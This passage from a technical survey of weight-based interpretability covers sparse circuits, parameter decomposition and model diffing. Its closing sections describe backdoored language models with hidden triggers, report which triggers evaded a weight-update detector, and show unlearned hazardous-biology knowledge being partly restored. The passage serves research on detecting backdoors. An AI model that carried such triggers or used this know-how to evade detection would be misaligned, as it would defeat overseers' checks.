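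Turner and colleagues suspect that tokens and transcoder features are the wrong basis. For example, a rule that word endings lead to word beginnings might be a single connection between two groups of tokens, but in their description it takes a separate weight for every pair. Some of their transcoder's features were also polysemantic. I find their explanation plausible, but nobody has yet found a basis in which even this small model becomes sparse enough to read.

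### Weighting connections by coactivation

A cheaper way to find useful connections is to check which components are active together. Ameisen and colleagues used two scores for this in their work on attribution graphs. For a source feature i and a target feature j with virtual weight V, they are

ERA = V · E[a_i · 1(a_j > 0)],

TWERA = V · E[a_i a_j] / E[a_j],

where a_i and a_j are the activations, E is an average over a dataset, and 1(a_j > 0) is 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise. ERA stands for expected residual attribution, and the TW in TWERA for target-weighted.

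Suppose the virtual weight V is 1, the source has an activation of 2 on 10% of tokens, and the target has an activation of 3 on half of those tokens and is inactive elsewhere. ERA is then 0.05 × 2 = 0.1. TWERA is (0.05 × 6)/(0.05 × 3) = 2, because it averages the source's activation only over tokens where the target is active. If another source has a virtual weight of 40 to the same target but the two are never active together, its ERA and TWERA are both 0.

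These scores connect the weights to evidence from individual inputs. ERA averages a direct edge in an attribution graph over many prompts, counting the edge as zero where the target is inactive. It therefore has the same weakness as a graph that leaves out inactive features. If a source with a weight of −40 switches the target off whenever the source is active, the two never coactivate and the score is 0, even though the connection is important. Turner and colleagues recompute the target's activation without the weight to detect cases where the target would otherwise have been active. Apart from these cases, they found effectiveness and the coactivation scores quite similar.

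TWERA can also differ greatly from the virtual weights. A tiny weight between two features that are often active together may outrank a much larger one, so the ranking depends heavily on the dataset.

### Describing features from their connections

Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, avoid datasets almost completely. Their method, WeightLens, assumes that a virtual weight is meaningful only if it is much larger than the others into the same feature. It describes a transcoder feature in three steps:

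1. Compute the virtual weight from every token to the feature, and keep the extreme values (at least 4 or 4.5 standard deviations from the average, depending on the model).
2. Find earlier features with unusually large weights to this one, and add the tokens that describe them.
3. Run the model on each of these tokens alone, and keep only those that activate the feature.

The second step matters for a feature in layer 20 of the model Gemma-2-2B that responds to the word "all". Its largest direct weights come from "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it. But it also has a very large weight from a feature in layer 18, and that feature's largest weights come from "all", "All" and "ALL". An attribution graph for the prompt "The team completed all" contained the same connection between the two features.

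WeightLens found tokens that passed the third step for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. A language model usually graded the Gemma descriptions as clearer than ones based on the text that activates each feature most, but also as more likely to miss some of what the feature responds to.

The method works poorly for features that depend on context, which are especially common in the middle layers. For example, one feature in Gemma responds to code that uses the plotting library matplotlib. A feature for words like "plots" and "plotted" connects strongly to it, but those words alone don't activate the matplotlib feature, so the third step discards them. The word "receptor" does activate it and stays in the description. The weights contained the right connection, but confirming it would have required running longer inputs.

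### Training with mostly zero weights

Another approach is to train a model to have few connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero, keeping fewer entries as training went on. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Leo Gao argues in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that this approach is a straightforward way to rule out interference weights.

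To measure the benefit, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they learned a mask that kept as few nodes as possible and fixed the rest at their mean activations. A node is a neuron or a single channel of an attention head or the residual stream. At the same level of performance, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar loss on ordinary text.

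The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. The first neuron controls where a later attention head attends. The head copies the second neuron's value, which determines the closing mark. The main components of this circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so Gao and colleagues think someone could have found it without choosing a task first. They doubt this would work for a second circuit, which tracks how deeply lists are nested and whose components have 283 connections.

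However, that second circuit helped predict where the model would fail. It estimates depth by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens, so two brackets give an average of 0.2 in 10 tokens but only 0.05 in 40. The model should therefore make mistakes on long lists, and it did, even with nothing removed. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistakes.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect the method to produce frontier models. They have also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and mapped the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other type. They describe these results as preliminary.

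### When small circuits are unfaithful

A circuit can be small and easy to understand and still work differently from the model it came from. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained two-layer sparse models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the finding that their circuits are smaller. Drori then used the same kind of mask on a nonsense task, in which "when leo went to the woods," should continue with "is", and the same sentence about Rita with "when". A circuit of about 30 nodes was more than 95% accurate, even though the model had presumably never learned this task. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" was easier and needed about 10 nodes.

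Some circuits for real tasks also behaved differently from the full model. In the full model, an attention head used for choosing pronouns attended strongly to the name. In the circuit, the same head attended equally to every token, and the circuit worked only because the remaining nodes were nearly inactive everywhere except at names. Other nodes changed meaning, including one that was positive for male names in the full model but negative for female names in the circuit.

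The clearest failure was on new inputs. In a prompt such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", the answer is "him", because the pronoun refers to the first person named. Drori searched for circuits using only prompts with one male and one female name. On these prompts, a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person's gender. The full model was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it can't have relied on that shortcut, but many of the circuits did.

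Drori blames the search for small circuits, not sparse training. Drori's experiments set the removed nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues replaced them with their mean activations. Using zeros gave smaller circuits, but Drori thinks using means might have been more faithful, so the problem may not affect both studies equally. Gao and colleagues' prediction about long lists held in the full model, which is better evidence for their account of that circuit than the circuit's small size.

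### When a single weight matters

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim ask whether a short rule can predict where in a text a weight matters. They remove one weight at a time from an otherwise intact model, so they don't have to search for circuits. For each weight, they find the tokens where the output changes most and have a language model write up to 100 candidate rules as short Python functions. For example, one weight matters when the current word is "import" or "from".

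They test each rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applies, and then only where it doesn't. Suppose removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it where the rule applies reduces the increase to 0.0001, the rule recovers 90% of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else reduces the increase only to 0.0009, those positions account for 10%. A good rule must recover at least 75% of the effect, leave no more than 25% for the other positions, and apply to at most half of all tokens, which excludes rules that succeed by covering almost everything.

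The table shows how many of the sampled nonzero weights had a rule that still worked on new text. The stricter test requires a reliably high average score across ten separate samples of text.

| Model | One sample of new text | Ten samples, stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
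| Pythia-70M (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages change with the language model that writes the rules, but the four models stay in the same order. The percentages may also be too low, because the rules test only for specific words near the current token and can't express conditions such as whether a phrase refers to a person.

Some of the rules divide a neuron's role into smaller parts. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model responds to numbers, and each of its nine input weights has its own rule, including ones for numbers with one, two or three digits. But a rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes. Almost none of the weights in the dense models passed the stricter test, so single weights are probably too small a unit for explaining an ordinary network.

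## Splitting the weights into parts and finding which parts an input uses

Single weights may be too small a unit for attribution, and whole weight matrices are too large because each takes part in everything its layer does. Parameter decomposition is a way to find units in between. It writes the weights as a sum of parts, called parameter components, and trains them so that the network needs only a few for each input. The components are the same for every input, but which ones the network needs depends on the input.

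### A matrix made of two parts

The simplest kind of part is a rank-one matrix, UVᵀ, which consists of an input vector V and an output vector U. Multiplying it by an activation vector x gives (V · x)U, so the dot product V · x sets how much of U the part adds to the output. For example, let

W = U1V1ᵀ + U2V2ᵀ, with V1 = (1, 1), U1 = (2, 1), V2 = (1, −1), U2 = (1, 3).

The rows of W are then (3, 1) and (4, −2).

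| Input | V1 · x | V2 · x | Added by part 1 | Added by part 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 4 | 0 | (8, 4) | (0, 0) | (8, 4) |
| (2, −2) | 0 | 4 | (0, 0) | (4, 12) | (4, 12) |
| (3, 1) | 4 | 2 | (8, 4) | (2, 6) | (10, 10) |

The input (2, 2) needs only part 1. We could remove part 2, or half of it, without changing the output. The individual weights don't show this, because all four of them contribute to the output on (2, 2).

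W can be split in other ways. Splitting it by column also gives two rank-one parts, with input vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), but the input (2, 2) then uses both. The first split uses fewer parts per input if most inputs are multiples of (1, 1) or (1, −1), and the column split uses fewer if most inputs have only one nonzero entry. So the choice depends on the data as well as the weights.

An input may also not need a part because later steps discard what the part adds. In the pentagon example from the previous section, we can split the matrix that reads the two-dimensional stream into five parts, one for each output. When only feature 1 is present, the part for output 2 adds 0.31. The model then subtracts 0.31 and applies ReLU, so output 2 is 0 whether the part is kept, halved or removed. Halving or removing the parts for outputs 3, 4 and 5 doesn't change those outputs either. The input therefore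 needs only one of the five parts, although the matrix could be written as a sum of two. These methods handle superposition by allowing more parts than dimensions.

### From gradient scores to random removal

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first of these methods, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). Each of its components was a full set of weights for the network. Training had three aims: the components should add up to the original weights, the network should need few of them for each input, and each should be simple, which in practice meant low-rank matrices in few layers. To find the components needed for an input, APD scored them all with gradients and kept the k highest. It then ran the network using only the sum of those k as its weights, and adjusted the components to reproduce the original output. APD recovered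 the known mechanisms of three toy models, including one whose mechanisms spanned several layers.

APD was impractical for anything larger. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) point out in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* that a hundred components take as much memory as a hundred copies of the network. Researchers also had to choose k in advance, and the method worked only in a narrow range of settings. Gradients also often poorly predict the effect of removing a component.

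Their replacement, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), uses rank-one parts that each belong to a single matrix. For a 768-by-768 matrix, storing one part takes 1,536 numbers instead of 589,824. Researchers can later group parts that work together into larger components.

SPD also replaces the gradient scores with a direct test. Every part has a causal importance g between 0 and 1 on each input, which a small auxiliary network predicts from the activations. During training, SPD multiplies each part by a mask

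m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A part with g = 1 always keeps its full strength, while a part with g = 0 may have any strength from nothing to full. One loss penalises changes in the network's output, and another penalises high values of g. Together they push g down wherever the output can tolerate the part's removal, so nobody has to choose k.

The random number helps rule out parts that the network doesn't contain, which could appear if each mask were simply set to g. Suppose a layer passes on a two-dimensional vector unchanged. Two parts can do this, one for each dimension, and most inputs need both. A decomposition could instead have a separate part for every direction that occurs in the data. For the input (0.6, 0.8), the part with U = V = (0.6, 0.8) gives the right output by itself, so with masks set to g, this decomposition would seem to use fewer parts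 per input. With random masks, it gives wrong outputs because unneeded parts are sometimes on. If the part for the direction (1, 0) is fully on, it adds (0.6, 0), and the output becomes (1.2, 0.8).

SPD was a method for toy models until *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Riggs, 2025) adapted it to text. In the paper's example, "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", the second "bank" probably matters more to "manager" than the first. The original auxiliary networks took one activation at a time as input, so they would have had to give both occurrences the same importance.

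### Searching for the most damaging removal

Random masks test the average effect of removing parts, so a decomposition can pass that test even if some combinations of removals ruin the output. When Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained a decomposition on random masks alone in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the worst combinations made the output worse than random. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which Goodfire published in May 2026, therefore also uses gradient ascent to find the values of r that change the output most. It then trains the parts and their importances to withstand the masks with those values.

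VPD writes each weight matrix as

W = Σ U_c V_cᵀ + Δ,

where Δ is whatever the parts leave out. It minimises the loss

L = ½·L_adv + ½·L_rand + 0.0002·L_imp + 0.0001·L_freq + 10⁷·L_Δ.

The five terms are:

- L_adv is the KL divergence between the original output and the output under the most damaging masks the search has found.
- L_rand is the same divergence under random masks.
- L_imp adds up g^p over all parts and averages the total over positions in the text. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, so the term comes closer to counting the parts with nonzero importance.
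- L_freq penalises parts that many positions need.
- L_Δ is the mean squared size of the entries of Δ. The importance of Δ is always 0, so the masks can remove it too.

The fourth term, L_freq, discourages a rank-one part from combining two unrelated functions. Suppose a part has an importance of 1 at eight positions, four for each function. Splitting it in two leaves L_imp unchanged, because there are still eight uses in total. L_freq multiplies each part's total use n by log₂(1 + n). Before averaging, it is 8 × log₂ 9 ≈ 25.4 for the combined part and 2 × 4 × log₂ 5 ≈ 18.6 for the two separate parts, so training favours the split.

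### Why removal must work in any combination

VPD requires that the output stay the same under every combination of full and partial removals of the unneeded parts. A weaker requirement would be that it stay the same when all of them are removed together. Suppose one part adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so the weaker requirement would allow an importance of 0 for both. Removing only one shifts the logit by 3, so VPD counts both as important.

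Bushnaq and colleagues describe an extreme case that the weaker requirement would allow. For every training input, one could invent a part that produces the right output by itself, with an importance of 1 on that input and 0 on all others. The result would be a lookup table of the training data, with no information about how the network works. This lookup table would fail once the masks turned on parts meant for other inputs.

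The stricter requirement also lets researchers combine explanations of different outputs. If one input uses the parts in set A and another uses those in set B, a network with both sets should give the right output on both inputs, because each output stays right whatever amount of the unused parts is included.

### The parts of a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters. They gave its 24 attention and MLP matrices 38,912 possible parts, but only about 10,000 were still in use at the end of training. On average, each position in a text needed 205 of these, or 2.1%. A separate transformer predicted each part's importance from the target model's activations.

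They then ran the model with different masks, leaving out Δ. The last column gives the share of the original training run that the model had completed when it reached the same loss.

| Parts in use | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
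| Each part scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The parts add up almost exactly to the original weights, so most of the error comes from treating some parts as unneeded. The loss rises from 2.71 to 3.02, which is no better than the original model's loss after 8% of its training. The only published comparison that Bushnaq and colleagues know of is a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features, for which the figure was 10% when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4. VPD replaced the matrices of every layer, but in a far smaller model, and the percentages depend on how efficiently each model was trained.

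Many parts have recognisable roles. In the second layer, for example, one part of the key matrix responds to "it", and one part of the query matrix responds to forms of "to be" and similar verbs. An attention head compares queries from the attending token with keys from earlier tokens. The query part is highly active on most of these verbs, including the "is" in "she is", but it is usually important only after words such as "it" or "there". A query affects attention only if a key matches it, and "she" doesn't produce a matching key.

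Most parts of the attention matrices also span several heads. One head mainly attends to the previous token, but other heads in the same layer attend to it too. One part of the query matrix and one part of the key matrix together account for much of this behaviour across the heads. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query part, attention to recent tokens fell sharply. Scoring each head separately would have divided this mechanism among several units.

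### How much robustness is enough

Bushnaq and colleagues searched for masks that damage the decomposition and measured how far the output diverged from the original after different numbers of search steps. The output stayed close to the original after a short search but not after a long one.

| Search steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

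A model that gave every token in this vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. The masks after 160 steps therefore do much more damage than uniform guessing would, even though they weaken only parts that VPD had labelled as at least partly unneeded.

Bushnaq and colleagues argue against requiring complete robustness to masks, because that would exclude decompositions that seem reasonable. Suppose an input doesn't use 100 of the parts, but each still shifts a logit slightly through interference, half of them by +0.1 and half by −0.1. With all of them present, the shifts cancel, and random masks typically leave a total shift of about 0.3. But a search that keeps every positive shift and removes every negative one produces a shift of 5.

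Their evaluation uses the same values of r on all 128 texts in a batch to make the search less sensitive to this kind of noise. A mask must then damage many outputs at once, so it is more likely to reveal a systematic fault. As a practical standard, they also suggest deciding which removals someone might really carry out, and on which inputs, and checking that the decomposition can withstand those. For example, a set of parts chosen to erase knowledge of biology is unlikely to match the noise on an unrelated text. They admit they have no fully satisfying answer and expect that much more robustness is still possible.

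This standard seems better suited to editing than to attribution. Someone editing a network only needs the particular removal they make to be safe. But listing the 205 parts an input used implies that it didn't use the thousands of others, and the longer searches show that this can be badly wrong.

### A fair comparison with transcoders

Transcoders replace an MLP with a different kind of function, while VPD's parts use the original architecture. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLPs of their model with each method's reconstruction and measured the rise in loss. With the usual training objectives, VPD raised the loss less than transcoders did for the same number of active units, whether they counted units per matrix, units per MLP or the total number of active parameters.

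However, VPD is trained to match the model's final output, while transcoders are usually trained to match each MLP's output. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders on the final output too, VPD's overall lead disappeared. The results then depended on whether the transcoders received the original model's activations or activations containing errors from earlier transcoders. The table gives the rise in loss for transcoders that each replace one layer.

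| Method | Tested on original activations | Tested with earlier errors included |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained with earlier errors included | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

The best transcoders beat or match VPD under the conditions they were trained for, but do far worse under the others. They seem to have learned to compensate for a particular pattern of errors, which improves the output without making them more like the MLPs they replace. VPD's stability is better evidence for it than its lead in the first comparison.

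VPD also shows less feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one general feature with several narrow ones. When Bushnaq and colleagues enlarged a transcoder from about 4,000 to 32,000 features, 57% of the features in the smaller version had more than one close match in the larger one. For VPD, with eight times as many parts available, the figure was 2.7%. Part of this gap may arise because VPD's parts match less well between runs in general. Between runs with different random starting points, the average similarity of the best matches was about 0.5 for VPD's vectors and 0.81 for ordinary single-layer transcoders. But the number of parts VPD used, which doesn't depend on matching, stayed about the same as the number available grew.

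### Tracing one prediction through the parts

To show how parts affect one another on a particular prompt, Bushnaq and colleagues built attribution graphs. The edge from a source part s to a later part t is

A_(s→t) = g_s · a_s · ∂a_t/∂a_s,

where a is a part's activation (the dot product V · x) and g_s is the source's importance. They block the gradient at all other parts, so the edge measures only the direct effect. Unlike the edges between transcoder features, these may pass through the model's MLP neurons and attention patterns, where a gradient describes only small changes.

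On the prompt "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". A typical prompt needs hundreds of parts, but learning new importances for this prediction alone, using both random and adversarial masks, left 150. Of the two strongest paths to "her", one carries information that "princess" is female to the next position through attention in the last layer, and the other responds to the verb "lost" and promotes pronouns. Removing one part of the first path from the original model changes its top prediction to "his".

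Repeating the search without random or adversarial masks gave a graph of only six parts, almost exactly those on the two main paths. With only these parts, the model gives "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the original model does, and it still predicts "her" when "lady" replaces "princess". But adversarial masks reduce the probability to below 0.0005, compared with 0.443 for the 150-part graph. The six parts are enough to produce the answer, but the original model also runs many other computations, some of which favour different words. The small graph leaves out whatever counteracts them.

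A second example tests the graphs against the original model. On the prompt "< u , v >", the model must use the opening bracket to predict the closing one, which it gives a probability of 0.547. The graph for this prediction has 158 parts. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the graph's second-layer attention outputs at the position of "v" from the original model, the probability fell to 0.015. Removing them from the graph under adversarial masks gave 0.021, close to the real effect. Under masks equal to the importances, the probability stayed near 1. A circuit can therefore reproduce an output and still mispredict the effect of removing one of its parts. Most circuit searches use no adversarial masks, so Bushnaq and colleagues expect many published circuits to have the same fault.

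### Editing a part by hand

If a part does what its description says, changing its output vector should change the model's behaviour predictably. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a part that is active at the start of emoticons such as ":)" and rarely elsewhere. They replaced its output vector with a multiple of the vector for the letter "o" to make the model complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit raised the probability of "o" after the opening character and had limited effects on other text.

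Bushnaq and colleagues compared the hand edit with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small low-rank change to a weight matrix. With ten training examples, LoRA had smaller side effects than the hand edit on text near the emoticons but larger ones elsewhere. With 947 examples, LoRA had smaller side effects in both places. Unlike LoRA, the hand edit needs no training examples of the new behaviour. But Bushnaq and colleagues say that they cherry-picked the task because the model had a few parts devoted almost entirely to emoticons, so the result shows only that such an edit is possible.

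### Decomposing only what one task needs

Decomposing a whole model is wasteful if the question concerns only a few of its outputs. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, avoid this by training on both the target inputs and ordinary text, and by using the remainder Δ to capture everything outside the target. The ordinary text is needed because running VPD on the target inputs alone would not constrain how the parts behave on other inputs.

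On target inputs, adversarial masks can remove any amount of Δ, so the explicit parts have to reproduce the output without it. On ordinary text, Δ stays fully on. The importance penalty applies to the explicit parts on both kinds of input but never to Δ. A mechanism that only ordinary text needs therefore adds less to the loss in Δ than in an explicit part, so training leaves it in Δ.

In one test, Vigouroux and Sharkey took the model that Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed and targeted CSS, the language that sets the style of web pages. The targeted decomposition needed about 7% of the computation of the full one and produced 1,638 parts instead of 9,972. A model made only of these parts had a divergence of about 0.6 from the original on CSS and at least 2 on every other language they tried. On English text, it tended to predict "the" repeatedly.

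Vigouroux and Sharkey also decomposed a 12-layer model for two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which Python programmers almost always continue with "np" and "pd". Some of the 248 parts they found affected only one of the prompts. Removing these parts erased the completions and left the model's predictions on other text almost unchanged, with a divergence below 0.01. When they left ordinary text out of the decomposition, removing any of the resulting parts had large side effects.

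In a harder test, Vigouroux and Sharkey rescaled and swapped the output vectors of two parts, one specific to each prompt. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np". Training had rewarded the parts for being removable but not for being exchangeable, so this result is good evidence that they carry the associations. Vigouroux and Sharkey tried only two pairs of parts, chosen in advance, and both swaps worked. They note that short memorised sequences are relatively easy to edit and that knowledge about the world will probably be harder.

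A targeted decomposition can merge parts that are always active together on the target data, so its parts are not simply a subset of those from a full decomposition. The choice of data therefore also determines how finely the method divides the weights. For the same two prompts, a targeted decomposition of the four-layer model found 77 parts, while the full decomposition used 1,708.

Both versions can miss redundant parts. In the earlier example y = min(1, h1 + h2), with both units at 1, either unit alone is enough to keep y at 1. If a different part of the weights produces each unit, the method can give the first part an importance of 1 and the second an importance of 0, because removing any amount of the second leaves y at 1. The method then omits one of the two causes. Vigouroux and Sharkey confirmed this in a toy model they had forced to learn the same copying task in two attention layers,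 where the decomposition missed many of the duplicate parts.

To look for the same problem in language models, they removed each part twice, once from the full model and once from a model containing only the active parts. If removing a part has little effect on the full model but a much larger effect on the reduced one, the full model probably has a backup for that part. They found preliminary signs of backups for CSS but not for the two Python prompts. The test works for only a small fraction of parts, so it may have missed other backups, and removing every listed part to erase a fact could leave a working copy of it in Δ.

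## Attributing behaviour to the weight changes made by fine-tuning

Each weight of a fine-tuned model equals the base model's weight plus the change made by fine-tuning. Researchers therefore don't have to learn how to divide the weights, as they do in parameter decomposition. If only the fine-tuned model misbehaves, they can start by examining the changes. Studying such differences between models is called model diffing. Anthropic compares it to the "diff" tools that show programmers which 50 lines changed in a million-line program.

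### Subtracting the base model

For one weight matrix, the weight update is ΔW = W_tuned − W_base. If the activation vector a enters the matrix, the update adds ΔW·a to the output. For example, let the rows of the matrices be

W_base: (2, 1) and (0, 1),

W_tuned: (2.8, 0.4) and (3, 5),

ΔW: (0.8, −0.6) and (3, 4).

| Input | Base output | Fine-tuned output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, −3), an ordinary prompt | (5, −3) | (10, −3) | (5, 0) |
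| (3, 4), a prompt with a secret trigger | (10, 4) | (10, 29) | (0, 25) |

The update alone shows that training mostly changed the second row. But on the ordinary prompt, the two changes in that row contribute 3 × 4 = 12 and 4 × (−3) = −12, which cancel. On the trigger they contribute 9 and 16. The contribution of each weight change therefore depends on the activation it multiplies. For a target f further on in the network, the gradient estimate for the change in the weight from input j to output i is

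ΔW_ij · a_j · ∂f/∂y_i,

where y_i is the matrix's output i. This is the same estimate as activation difference times gradient, applied to a weight, so it fails in the same way where f is strongly nonlinear.

In a deep network, the activations entering a matrix also change, because fine-tuning has altered earlier layers. The full difference in the matrix's output is

W_tuned a_tuned − W_base a_base = ΔW a_tuned + W_base (a_tuned − a_base).

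The first term comes from this matrix's own update. The second comes from updates to earlier layers, which change the input to this matrix's old weights. A layer that fine-tuning left untouched can therefore produce very different outputs, and comparing its weights before and after fine-tuning would not reveal this.

### Turning the update into an alarm

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, look for new behaviours in the singular vectors of the update. The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one parts,

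ΔW = Σ σ_i u_i v_iᵀ,

ordered from the largest σ to the smallest. Each v_i is an input direction and each u_i an output direction. All have length 1, the input directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. In the example, σ1 = 5, v1 = (0.6, 0.8) and u1 = (0, 1), while σ2 = 1, v2 = (0.8, −0.6) and u2 = (1, 0).

A simple case suggests why a learned behaviour might occupy one of these rank-one parts. Suppose training repeatedly fits a single example, and the matrix M always receives the same input v. If f is the loss as a function of z = Mv, the gradient of the loss with respect to M is (∇_z f)vᵀ. Every step has the same factor vᵀ, so the total update remains a single rank-one part, however many steps are taken. Real fine-tuning uses many examples, and their updates can mix.

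The method works as follows:

1. Compute ΔW for the two matrices in each layer that write to the residual stream, one in the attention block and one in the MLP.
2. Keep the output directions u_i with the 20 largest σ from each matrix, which gives 40 per layer.
3. Run the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations. For each direction, record the lowest and highest cosine similarity with the residual stream at any token.
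4. Flag a new input if any token falls outside any of these ranges, then widen the range to include it.

Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. If the matrix's output were the whole residual stream in the example, the similarity to u1 would be −3/√109 = −0.29 on the ordinary prompt and 29/√941 = 0.95 on the trigger. Checking for values outside a normal range of −0.4 to 0.4 would detect the trigger.

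Other layers can also raise the similarity to u1, so a flag is weaker than an attribution. Suppose another layer adds (0, 40) to the stream on the ordinary prompt. The total is then (10, 37) and its similarity to u1 is 0.97, although this matrix's update added nothing along u1. The update's own contribution along u1 is σ1(v1 · a), which is 25 on the trigger and 0 on the ordinary prompt.

Among n similar conversations, the newest has a 1/n chance of having the highest value for a given direction and the same chance of having the lowest, so with t directions the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. For 1,000 directions and 50,000 conversations, this is 4%. The measured rates were around 1% or less, presumably because one unusual conversation often has the highest or lowest value for many directions.

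### What the alarm caught

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the method on models with backdoors, which comply with harmful requests only if the prompt contains a trigger. They set the normal ranges using about 50,000 conversations from two public collections and measured false alarms on later, held-out conversations. They report that the method caught every attack on some of the models and that the false alarm rate was under 1.2%. The table gives some of their averages.

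| How the backdoor was trained | Trigger | Flagged from the prompt | Flagged by the end of the answer | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | One word | 100% | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | Any of three words | 27% | 67% | 0.24% |
| Full fine-tuning | One word | 82% | 99% | 0.97% |
| Full fine-tuning | Two words together | 38% | 56% | 1.04% |
| Full fine-tuning | Either of two words | 47% | 73% | 1.04% |
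| Poisoned human feedback | One trigger per model | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% |

The result for "two words together" is weak partly because it averages three models at five stages of training, and two of those stages came before the backdoors took hold at around step 250. From step 300 onwards the average is 72%, but individual checkpoints still range from 17% to 100%. Some checkpoints also had false positive rates of up to 1.4%.

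Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the missed detections in the LoRA model with three trigger words to the choice of words. Two of them, "2024" and "OpenAI", are common in the conversations used to set the ranges, so the model's response to them counts as normal. This explains only part of the failure. With rarer words, detection from the prompt rose from 27% to 53%, but detection by the end of the answer rose only from 67% to 70%.

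They also tested three models that had undergone unlearning, a kind of fine-tuning meant to remove knowledge or abilities. The method flagged 95.42% of relevant conversations for a model trained to block harmful content, 91% for one trained to forget Harry Potter, and 36.21% for Zephyr-RMU, trained to forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity. False positive rates were between 0.7% and 1.8%.

Detection shows only that a direction is unusually active, so they also intervened. When an input triggered an alarm, they removed the flagged direction from the residual stream x:

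x ← x − (x · u)u.

In the small example, this turns (10, 29) into (10, 0). The base model would have given (10, 4), so the edit removes more than fine-tuning added. In Zephyr-RMU, unlearning had lowered accuracy on a test of hazardous biology from 63.7% to 31.2%, and the intervention raised it to 56.2%, recovering about 77% of the loss. This required narrower ranges, which had a false positive rate of 8.54%. At a false positive rate of 0.94%, accuracy reached only 39.7%. General knowledge scores hardly changed, which suggests that the directions were suppressing biology answers.

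The same intervention failed on the Harry Potter model, which mentioned the books again but credited them to R. L. Stine. Perhaps the detected directions affect whether the model discusses the books but don't contain the false facts it learned.

Zhong and Raghunathan also ran the same million conversations through three ordinary chat models and read the ones that set the ends of the ranges. Requests involving the image generator Midjourney made up 1.6% of these for OLMo, 1.0% for Qwen and 0.5% for Llama. They found such requests in OLMo's fine-tuning data, which is public. This confirms that OLMo was trained on the topic, but identifying which examples caused the update would require training-data attribution.

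### Why activation methods can miss a rare trigger

Activation methods can describe only what happens on the inputs someone runs. A sparse autoencoder trained on data without the trigger is unlikely to learn a feature for it, and a classifier needs labelled examples. Zhong and Raghunathan cite tests of concept detection in which the F1 score (which penalises both misses and false alarms) of sparse autoencoders fell from 0.70 to 0.24 when the share of positive examples dropped from half to 1%.

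One of the five models trained with poisoned human feedback illustrates the problem. Principal components separated prompts with and without the trigger when the data included 313 triggered prompts, but not when it included only 10, because other differences between prompts then dominated the variation.

Comparing a fine-tuned model's activations with the base model's doesn't always reveal which prompts contain a trigger. As a baseline, Zhong and Raghunathan ran both models on each prompt and flagged the prompts where the activations differed most. At a false positive rate of at most 2% on ordinary conversations, this caught 97% and 96% of triggered prompts in two of the five models but only 12%, 52% and 20% in the others. In the model where it caught 12%, it flagged 72% of harmful prompts that had no trigger. Fine-tuning had taught these models both to refuse harmful requests and to obey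 the trigger. The size of the difference reflects both changes, but looking at separate directions in the activations can distinguish them.

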